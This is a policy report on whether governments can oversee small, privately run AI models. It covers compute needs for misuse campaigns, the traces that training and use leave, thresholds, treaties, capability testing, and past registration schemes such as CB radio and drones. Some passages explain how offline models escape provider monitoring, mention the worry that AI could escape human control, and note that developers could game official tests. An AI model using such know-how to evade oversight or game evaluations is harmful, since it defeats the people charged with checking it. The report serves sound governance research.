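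| Campaign | Real case | What Puri simulated | Fastest pace needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | About 65,000 posts by 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens, over 15–30 days | 8 tokens a second |
| Phishing | Fake staff emails that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, over 15–30 days | 10 tokens a second |
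| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams that imitate a relative or friend | Transcribing 2–10 seconds of speech, writing a short reply and speaking it | One reply every 1–2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images of real people | 75,000–150,000 images, over 50–100 days | One image every 29 seconds |

Puri describes the deepfake case as taking about a month for some 100,000 images, while the list of settings gives 50 to 100 days for the amounts in the table. The difference hardly matters, because the pace is almost the same.

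For all four campaigns, a single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range of computing. Ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates, and Puri says someone could buy them second-hand for thousands of dollars. Many ordinary business and research jobs need more computing than this, so an observer could not identify such a campaign from the amount of computing alone.

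The simulation measures how much content a small model could produce, but gives little evidence of whether the content would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models of this size could carry out these campaigns. The best evidence that they could is an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, cited by Puri, in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights wrote more persuasive political messages than a human control group. The evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from a study of Claude 3.5, a commercial model. Puri extends the finding to small models by noting that smaller open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking of chatbots.

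The simulation also skips some of the hard steps. In the phishing case, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts, and a disinformation campaign on the scale of Brexit needs thousands of social media accounts as well as posts. A lack of computing power probably never held such campaigns back. Cheap models remove the need to pay people to write the messages, but they don't supply the accounts.

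### The traces a model leaves

How much an outsider can see depends on what someone is doing with a model. Training a frontier model is the most visible step. It takes many specialised chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity, so chip suppliers, power companies and data-centre operators know that a large project is under way. They know much less about the training run itself. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute, 6.6 × 10^25 operations, "speculative". It is more confident in its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, of 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's notification threshold. An authority that wants to know how much compute a closed model took still has to rely largely on the developer.

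Training a small model from scratch is also beyond a home user. The 30-billion-weight model in the example above took 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train. A machine doing 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a top gaming card can sustain, would need more than 850 years. A developer therefore has to buy or rent many chips. A company that rents them out knows who is paying but may not know what the customer is training.

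Downloading leaves a smaller trace. A site such as Hugging Face can record which account or internet address requested a file, and the user's internet provider can see a large transfer. Neither record shows what happens to the file next. Someone who copies the file from a friend's disk or another site does not appear in the original site's records. A publisher can quickly lose control of copies. People downloaded DeepNude over 95,000 times in its first week, Puri reports, and mirror sites appeared after the original code repository shut down.

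Outsiders can't observe fine-tuning done at home. The small firm's fine-tuning run described earlier, on 100 million tokens, would take about 50 hours at the same 10^14 operations a second. Changing every weight in a model of that size needs more memory than a gaming card has, so a home user would have to train a small set of added weights or rent a larger machine. A rental company would have the customer's name and a bill, but the job would look like thousands of others. Distillation is more visible if the stronger model is closed, because the person doing it must send that model many questions and its owner can notice. If the stronger model is open-weight, the questions never leave the user's own hardware.

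How much anyone can observe of a running model depends almost entirely on whose computer it runs on. A company that runs a closed model for its customers can read their requests and close their accounts. Puri mentions that OpenAI did this to users involved in cyberattacks, and expects such action to make offline models more attractive to attackers. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers could watch them too, but customers who object can switch to another host. Hindustan Times found outside companies selling access to one DeepSeek model for less than DeepSeek charges. A model run on a user's own laptop has no hosting company to watch it. Lasn's models ran offline, with no account and no bill, and no one could tell from an electricity meter whether the computer was running a model or a video game.

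Use becomes visible again when the results reach other people. A victim sees the email, a social media company sees the accounts that post, a bank sees the payment, and a hacked firm may see strange traffic on its network. They see the harm or the attempt, but rarely the model behind it. According to Puri, reports of attacks seldom identify the model the attackers used, and it is hard to tell reliably from the content alone whether AI produced it. If someone only asks a model for advice, such as how to plan a crime, there may be nothing to see until the crime itself.

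### What remains costly or conspicuous

Training a frontier model is still expensive and hard to conceal, so officials can learn about these models by registering large developers. What they learn also gives them a rough forecast of what people may be able to run privately within about a year. AISI describes the lag between frontier models and privately run ones as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. However, the forecast depends on how accurate the lag estimates are, and a few months gives defenders little time for repairs.

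Very heavy inference is costly too. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at full effort on one set of puzzles. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a room full of equipment. But an expensive job isn't necessarily easy to notice, because someone who rents a server to attack a company pays the same sort of bill as someone who rents it to run a shop's chatbot. And if prices keep falling as they have, a job that takes a rented server now may soon need much less.

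Physical steps are the most durable obstacle. A model can describe how to make a pathogen, but someone still has to obtain materials, use equipment and develop the manual skill to make the procedure work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, in written tests, models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work.

A randomised trial in a real laboratory gave a much less dramatic result. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group,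 a difference well within what chance would produce.

The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, although this difference too could be due to chance. So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. A trained biologist might also gain more from a model than a novice does.

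The trial is good evidence that access to a model still falls some way short of the ability to cause a biological disaster. It is much weaker evidence about fraud or hacking, where the attacker doesn't need a laboratory. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each and involved no physical step, though an attacker would still have had to lure someone to a malicious page.

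## Could the legal thresholds be lowered to reach small AI systems?

The thresholds now stand at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the three American states. Legislators could try to reach small models by lowering them, but they would have to keep doing so because the training compute needed for any given ability keeps shrinking. Researchers were already arguing about this problem in 2023, before any of the state laws existed.

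### The licensing dispute of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply. Its 24 contributors included Hadfield, who co-wrote the registry proposal of the same year, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. To secure compliance, regulators could, for example, require a licence to deploy a model or a licence to develop one. A development licence, similar to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States, would apply earlier, which matters because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company may use a model internally without releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, and warned that it could overburden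 developers of the models that existed in 2023.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments should step in before a dangerous model is released, partly because abilities spread quickly. When Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on another model's answers to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that such imitations don't match the original.

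Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. They were responding to calls for licences from OpenAI and others. They argued that malicious developers would train without a licence, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and would have to monitor more of them as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had taken two months to train on 384 chips, and they estimated the cost at less than $1 million. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought this would work for a few years at most. They also feared that licensing would leave the market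 to a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products.

A 44-fold fall over seven years is only about 1.7-fold a year, well below the estimates for language models, so the example understates their case. Their argument also concerns the cost of training, but most people who run a small model wait for somebody else to train and publish it. The two sides disagree more about the value of delay than about the facts. A few years might be worth a lot if defenders used them to repair weaknesses, and very little if gaining them meant creating a permanent cartel. The American states have since chosen registration and reporting over licensing, so there is no record of how much delay licensing would have produced.

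### How fast a threshold would have to fall

Suppose that an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that better methods divide this amount by r every year. After t years it takes

operations needed = 10^26 ÷ r^t.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates of r from 3 to 60. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. The table applies three rates to a chip that sustains 10^14 operations a second, about as fast as the top gaming card described earlier.

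| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after five years | Time on one chip after five years | Years until one chip could finish within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | 130 years | 9.4 |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | 116 days | 4.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10^17 | 21 minutes | 2.5 |

The calculation makes the big assumption that progress continues at a steady rate. It seems very unlikely that a gaming card will train the equal of today's frontier models in 21 minutes by 2031, so the last row is less a forecast than evidence that a 60-fold rate can't continue for five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite in the treaty proposal discussed below. The table also ignores memory, and a gaming card would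 run out of it when training a large model. But the table holds the chip's speed constant and allows only one chip, whereas 130 of them could finish the job in the first row in a year.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a legislature would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 to 4 × 10^23 within five years to keep covering today's frontier abilities. Legislatures rarely revise a number that often. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the limit whenever better algorithms require it. That would make revisions faster, but each one would still bring more developers under the rules.

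### Who else a lower threshold would cover

The model with 30 billion weights in the earlier example took 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train. One with 7 billion weights, trained on the same amount of text, would take 6.3 × 10^23. A threshold meant to cover models of this size would have to be near 10^23, a thousandth of the American figure.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models different thresholds would cover. They expected the world's total computing for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets, and their model counts for 2023.

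| Training compute above | Counted for 2023 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 54 | no forecast | no forecast |
| 10^24 | 19 | no forecast | no forecast |
| 10^25 | 4 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Some of these models fall outside any given law, for example because their developers offer them only in other countries. The counts for the lower thresholds are probably much too low, because the database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited, heavily used or expensive to train. Even so, a threshold of 10^23 would have covered more than 13 times as many models in 2023 as one of 10^25. All the forecasts rise even if the thresholds stay the same, because developers use more compute each year.

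Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would suit an agency with a small staff, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, leaving small models further below it.

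Since no training threshold reaches people who only run a model, governments could try to limit the computing that people use for any purpose. Puri examined what would happen if they set such limits low enough to stop the four harmful campaigns described earlier. Puri estimated the computing needed for five ordinary jobs and reports that each needs more than any of the campaigns. Three of the jobs are fairly large:

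- training a system that recommends advertisements takes 10^18 to 10^19 operations;
- predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18;
- recognising objects for a self-driving car over four hours takes 10^16 to 10^17.

The other two jobs don't fit the claim. Puri's own figures are 10^14 to 10^15 operations for screening a company's email for phishing over a working day, and 10^13 to 10^14 for transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre. Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token. In Puri's smallest disinformation campaign, a model with 2 billion weights writes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens, which comes to

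2 × (2 × 10^9) × 50,000 × 50 = 10^16 operations.

That is at least ten times as much as the email screening and a hundred times as much as the call centre. The largest version of the campaign, with a model of 30 billion weights, comes to 6 × 10^17, within the range for the protein job. So the amounts needed for legitimate and harmful work overlap.

A limit on computation fails if the systems it is meant to stop use about as much computation as those it is meant to allow. A cap of 10^16 operations would stop most of the campaign's versions, but it would also stop the protein research and the self-driving car. A gaming card running at full speed performs that many operations in 100 seconds, so the cap would apply to anyone who owns one.

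### Ability added after training

Training compute is also a less reliable guide to ability than it used to be. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways to make a system more capable without changing the underlying model.

One way to make a model perform better is to use more compute when it runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or write several answers and combine them. With such a method, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 with 4 billion weights performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

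Connecting a model to other software can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown security flaw. Building such a system takes skill, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it for free. A model may also become more dangerous when its user has information the developer lacked, such as secret data on pathogens or a list of undisclosed software flaws.

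None of this adds to the compute used in training. The American state laws do count fine-tuning, but it uses so little compute that it hardly changes the total. A regulator could therefore have an accurate record of a model's training and still misjudge what its users can do with it. Lowering the threshold would add more models to the record but would not correct that misjudgement.

Goemans and colleagues argue that as widely available systems improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only a few companies have the best systems. They are answering the objection that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, since most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Their answer seems right for small AI, where the worry is what a person with modest means can do.

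### Very low limits and monitored chips

The most ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training above 10^24 operations. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Existing models would remain in use, but the ban would cover new models like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and even the 30-billion-weight model from the earlier example. Scher and colleagues also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they aim to prevent AI that far exceeds human abilities and escapes human control.

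Inspectors can't check a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The treaty would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each ran at half its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, together they would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, which is slow enough to discourage most people who might try to train in secret.

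That margin would not last. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after three years the same 16 chips could take about 54 days to match what a run of 10^24 operations achieves now. The coalition could reduce the number of chips allowed, but Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, although they think restricting research is normally a bad idea.

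A limit on computing would not slow that research enough by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing each one took to develop. About half could have been developed with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or on eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19, which the gaming card could perform in less than five days. These figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, so the true amounts were higher. But researchers with less computing would probably use it more carefully.

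The remaining option is a ban on certain research, which the coalition would have to enforce by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcement would still demand a lot from governments that have so far mostly asked developers for forms and reports. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

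In *The Closing Window*, Barnett accepts that even this kind of regime has a limit. If one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI by regulating computing power. Publishing such a model's weights could end their control sooner. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a published one would very likely run on computers that nobody monitors. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model. He thinks algorithmic progress and the release of weights are almost impossible to reverse, and doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in advance.

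The treaty would do little about existing small systems. The small firm's fine-tuning is far below the lowest limit, and a person could still run a downloaded model at home, even to prepare a phishing campaign.

### Testing what models can do

Regulators could instead test models for dangerous abilities, regardless of compute. Puri suggests tests for persuasion, deception and skills that have both harmful and legitimate uses, with closer review or restricted access for any model that does worryingly well. Unlike a compute threshold, this would cover dangerous small models without also covering harmless large ones.

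Open-weight models are in one respect easier to test, because an agency can download them without asking the developer. AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that public bodies can already do useful work of this sort. But there are far too many models to test them all, so an agency needs a quick way to choose. The quickest is to look at size or training compute, but testing was supposed to avoid relying on those measures. Popularity might be a better guide, since criminals are less likely to find a model that few people download.

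A test's results also depend on how hard the testers try. Anderljung and colleagues thought testers should ask whether a model makes harm easier than it already is with existing resources, such as information on the internet. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. Those are better questions than whether the model passes a fixed exam, but the answers change whenever somebody invents a new way of running or connecting models. Puri, like Guha and colleagues, worries that developers could game official tests.

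Testing can still help before release, when a developer can withhold the weights or add safeguards. After release, testers can warn banks, hospitals and software companies about what to expect, but they can't recall the copies or test every version that people fine-tune at home.

### Duties on large companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose imposing duties on companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development or on computing, instead of using individual models as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies produce frontier systems. Governments have long regulated banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change too fast for rules about each one.

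SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, began with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, the bill would cover far more than frontier models. Its sponsors later added a condition that the model must also have cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an agency with the power to update such criteria would struggle to keep up. They also point out that a powerful system now often combines several models with other software, so one can infer little about the whole system from the properties of one model.

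The three state laws base their duties partly on a company's revenue, but the company must also have trained a model above the compute threshold. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, a company whose largest model was GPT-5 would have no duties under those laws, however much it spent. A spending test would cover that company, and its duties could then extend to the software around its models, its internal use of them, and its protection of research secrets.

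This is the most practical of the three approaches for overseeing the frontier, because a large company is easy to find and its spending is harder to hide than a model's abilities. But it isn't designed to reach small developers. Falcon cost less than $1 million to train by Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, and the developer of a similar model today could remain far below any spending threshold. Goemans and colleagues also warn that rules for companies work poorly for open-weight models and for projects with many contributors, where no single organisation is responsible for the result. A large company could be required to test a model before publishing its weights, but the people who download them would not take on its duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this limit. Their proposal concerns the risks of the most advanced systems, and they note that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud,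 are already crimes, though some may need new laws.

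## What happened when governments registered cheap devices?

A government that wanted records of the AI that people run at home would have to register the models, the computers or their owners. Governments have tried similar rules for other cheap equipment. Romania made citizens register their typewriters, the United States licensed citizens' band radios, and Mexico has repeatedly tried to link every prepaid phone line to a named person. American agencies now register consumer drones and require serial numbers on many kits for home-assembled firearms. The evidence on these rules ranges from little more than the announcement in Romania's case to detailed audits of the American radio and drone rules.

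### Typewriters in Romania

On 28 April 1983 a decree took effect that required all Romanians to register their typewriters with the police. Its stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets, according to *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, an essay Time published soon afterwards. People abroad already knew about new restrictions on typewriters, because Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) covered them ten days before the decree took effect.

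A register like this might help the police because an examiner can sometimes match a leaflet to a typewriter by the small flaws in a worn machine's letters. But the examiner needs a page from the same machine for comparison, and a list of names and addresses doesn't provide one. An owner who planned to write leaflets also had an obvious reason not to register, and could keep the typewriter hidden in a cupboard.

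Registration gave the police a named person to suspect when a leaflet appeared. Time's essay was published too early to show how many owners complied or whether leaflets became rarer, and a police state's own figures on either would be hard to trust. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether such registers work, but better evidence that a government can use a register of writing machines to frighten people out of writing.

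### Citizens' band radio in the United States

In 1958 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, opened citizens' band (CB) radio to the public as a cheap two-way service for short-distance business and personal messages. American truckers used it in the 1970s to warn each other about police radar. Users needed a licence, but in practice it worked much like registration, because they did not have to show any need for a radio and an FCC examiner spent only about two minutes on each application. The best account of the scheme is *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which checks federal agencies for Congress.

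A five-year CB licence cost $20 until early 1975, when the FCC cut the fee to $4. The number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of that year. The lower fee may have contributed, although CB was also becoming fashionable. FCC commissioner Quello said in a speech that long waits for licences had often led to unlicensed use, and the FCC introduced an interim permit so that buyers could start transmitting almost at once. According to AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977), 20 million sets were in use by 1977 and even more people were licensed to use them, so the scheme reached a great many owners.

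Nobody knew how many CB users had no licence. When FCC inspectors checked trucks with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators were unlicensed, but truckers were hardly typical, since many used their radios to avoid speed and weight checks. Across the whole service, the FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators had no licence. Other estimates, which covered all violators, ranged from 50% to 80%. The FCC's own figure implies that about two-thirds of serious violators broke the rules even though they were licensed and the FCC had their names on file.

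The names were of limited use because the FCC couldn't easily connect a voice on the air with an entry in its files. Operators had to announce their call sign, a code that identified the station, but many used nicknames such as "Mule Skinner" instead. Failure to identify the station accounted for about a quarter of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in fiscal year 1974. A CB set can be located while somebody is transmitting, but FCC engineers had to drive around with direction-finding equipment to do it, and a search for one violator could take an hour. The FCC wanted 13 travelling teams but had money for only four.

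The penalties gave people who expected to break the rules a reason to stay off the register. The FCC could fine a licensed operator, but it normally sent an unlicensed one a warning letter for the same offence. When the Department of Justice prosecuted 29 truckers, all of them pleaded guilty or lost, but the FCC considered prosecution too severe for most cases. Even licensed violators risked little. Over three years the FCC imposed $488,000 in fines and collected $105,902, partly because it routinely cut $100 fines to $25.

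The rules were supposed to keep the channels usable for short, necessary messages, but they failed. GAO surveyed business users whose licences were about to expire. Of those who answered, 62% said they completed half or less of their communications on the first attempt, and 31% did not intend to renew, most often because hobby chatter congested the channels. More complete registration would probably not have solved this, because licensed users chattered too.

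The FCC considered making new sets transmit an identifying code automatically, but acknowledged several difficulties. Someone would have to record which code belonged to which owner and update the record whenever a set changed hands. Older sets would lack the feature, so it would take six to eight years for most sets in use to have it. Some owners would also alter their sets to defeat it.

By September 1982 the FCC had decided to give up individual CB licences and was waiting only for President Reagan to sign a bill that Congress had passed, according to Mayer's *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement* (1982). Congress also changed the law on fines to cover people who use radio services that need no individual licence, which dealt with the old imbalance. CB is now one of a group of low-power services whose users, with some exceptions, need no individual licence, according to ARRL's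 *FCC Personal Radio Service Revisions Will Affect GMRS, FRS, CB* (2017).

The FCC could still control CB through the equipment, and in 1975 it banned the sale of amplifiers that boosted CB sets beyond their legal power. It also kept individual licences for amateur radio operators, who had to pass a test, and planned to let volunteers from the amateurs' association run the tests. Hobbyists have a good reason to want an amateur licence because it opens frequencies and power levels that CB users can't lawfully use.

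### Prepaid phone lines in Mexico

Mexico set up its first register of mobile phone users in 2009 to fight extortion and kidnapping. Owners could register by text message or in a shop, but they needed a CURP, their number in the national population registry, which some elderly Mexicans had never obtained. The government threatened to cut off anyone who failed to register by April 2010. *Mexico Threatens to Cut Off Millions of Cell Phone Users* (Johnson, 2010) reported that 70% of the country's 83 million subscribers had registered as the deadline arrived. IEEE Spectrum's *Some Mexico's Cell Phone Owners Get a Service Reprieve* gave the official count as 58,297,065.

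The register collected 58 million entries in about a year, which suggests that registration can work on a large scale. But Banderas News reported that Carlos Orvañanos, an official who followed the scheme, complained that people had used fake CURP numbers or those of public officials and the system had not detected this. He thought a reliable version could be up to two years away. Under such a system, an extortionist could register in a stranger's name and count as compliant, leaving the police with the wrong person's details.

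Mexico repealed its mobile phone register in 2011 because it had not served its purpose and had led people to falsify data, according to CMS's *Controversy in Mexico around the creation of the National Registry*. *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013), by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, places the repeal three years after the register began. GSMA also found no evidence from any country that compulsory registration of SIM cards, the chips that connect phones to a network, reduces crime. The United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, New Zealand and Romania (which had once registered typewriters) all considered compulsory registration and decided against it. Reports pointed to the lack of evidence that it would help criminal investigations much.

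GSMA had an interest in this conclusion because operators do much of the work of registration. The lack of evidence also doesn't show that registers do nothing. To measure a register's effect, researchers would need to compare crime with what it would have been without the register, which is rarely easy when a government introduces one during a crime wave.

Mexico tried again to register mobile lines. In April 2021 the national data protection institute decided to challenge a new register in the Supreme Court. The current duty comes from guidelines that the telecommunications regulator issued in December 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico*, operators must link each line to a customer or user and began doing so on 9 January 2026. Lines without a registered user face suspension.

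According to Mexico News Daily's *Missed the deadline?*, registration is free, but the customer must now provide a valid official identity document as well as a CURP. Foreigners can use a passport or a resident visa. A suspended line can still reach emergency numbers and receive earthquake alerts, and its owner can use it to complete the registration. These exceptions make suspension a more credible threat, because the government can suspend a line without leaving its owner unable to call an ambulance.

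Even so, less than a week before the 30 June deadline, fewer than half of more than 140 million lines had a registered user, Mexico News Daily reported in *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered*. The government then moved the cutoffs to dates between mid-August and late December. Customers with a monthly contract no longer have to register, and the date for a prepaid line depends on the last digit of its number, according to Mexperience. The exemption makes sense because operators usually know who they bill each month.

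The share that had registered near the deadline was lower in 2026 than in 2010, although the 2026 figure counts lines and the 2010 figure counts subscribers. Stricter identity checks may partly explain the drop. They should make the entries more accurate, but they also make registering harder for honest people, and a criminal can still pay somebody with valid papers to register a line.

### Consumer drones in the United States

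In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register online. Owners gave their names and addresses, paid $5 and had to display a registration number on the aircraft. Owners who failed to register faced up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist who lived near Washington, challenged the registration rule in court and won. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", and a federal appeals court held that registration was plainly such a rule. The FAA argued that the law had always required aircraft to be registered and that it was only starting to enforce this for models. Kavanaugh (2017), writing for the court in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, replied that the FAA had never applied the old law to model aircraft and had now created new duties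 and penalties. He accepted that the rule might improve safety somewhat, but left it to Congress to lift the ban. Congress later restored the rule in a statute quoted by Rupprecht Law, the firm of one of the lawyers who had challenged the rule.

The share of owners who complied is hard to estimate. *Drones* (2024), an audit by the same office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites FAA estimates of about 727,000 commercial and 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022. The FAA based its forecasts on registrations, so the figures are of little use for counting owners who never registered. Recreational drones weighing up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt from registration.

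A number on a drone also doesn't help someone watching it from the ground. In January 2021 the FAA therefore issued a rule on Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". The FCC had considered much the same idea for CB. While a drone flies, it uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifying number and its position. A drone with Remote ID built in also broadcasts its operator's location. Owners of older drones can attach a separate module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead, or fly without Remote ID in designated areas.

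The FAA gave drone manufacturers until September 2022 and operators until September 2023 to comply with its Remote ID rule. It then told operators that it might not take action against violations before March 2024, because many could find it difficult or impossible to comply in time. New drones came with Remote ID, so buyers didn't have to do anything to get it. This is an advantage over the CB rule, which relied on each operator to announce a call sign.

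A police officer with a suitable receiver, close enough to pick up a drone's Remote ID signal, can learn where the operator is standing, but needs the FAA's records to get a name. In early 2024, officers had to request those records from one of 25 FAA agents, who served the whole country and also worked on matters such as drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this said that having to go through an agent would significantly delay their response. The state and local agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, and one said it did not know how to use it.

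The FAA had a register of drones, and the drones were broadcasting numbers that matched it. But during a wave of unexplained drone sightings in the north-eastern United States, Fox News reported that local authorities still could not search the records themselves.

The FAA has since built a system that lets authorised users look up registrations, and its staff demonstrated an application for police at a conference in March 2026. By May, the Department of Homeland Security had still not satisfied GAO that it had a plan for its own application, although it had expected to finish that work by August 2025. The FAA therefore took about a decade after the first registration rule to show local police a practical way to search the records. The delay was mostly an administrative failure that an agency could avoid next time.

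A criminal can fly an unregistered drone or disable its broadcast, but Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help them distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. Hadfield and colleagues made the same argument for AI registries, but it is more convincing for drones because people can still see a drone that broadcasts nothing.

### Home-assembled firearms in the United States

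American law doesn't require most people who assemble a firearm for their own use to register it or mark it with a serial number. Licensed manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on each firearm's frame or receiver, its main structural part, and licensed dealers must record whom they transfer it to. When police recover a gun, they can send the number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which uses these records to trace the gun from its maker to a buyer without the owner having to file anything.

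Gun dealers' records remain useful after the dealers close. Of almost 1.28 million trace requests in 2022 and 2023, ATF completed 46% using records from closed dealers. A completed trace doesn't necessarily solve a crime, since the gun may have changed hands many times after the first sale. Tracing is still the clearest success among the five cases, and it depends on sellers keeping records as part of their ordinary business.

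Home-assembled guns bypass this system. Companies sold kits of parts, including unfinished frames, without serial numbers or background checks because ATF had not regarded the unfinished frames as firearms. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes an April 2022 ATF rule that counts a kit as a firearm if someone can readily turn it into a working one. Sellers of these kits now have the same duties as sellers of other firearms. A licensed dealer who acquires a gun without a serial number must also mark it within seven days or before passing it on, whichever comes first. A person who assembles a gun and keeps it still has no federal duty to mark it.

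The rule therefore creates no register of owners, and there is no compliance rate to report. For buyers, the main change is that a kit covered by the rule requires a background check and has a serial number. Law enforcement officials worry that, without these requirements, people legally barred from owning guns could get them through kits. Others argue that officials overstate the value of serial numbers and that the marking requirements are onerous and unnecessary.

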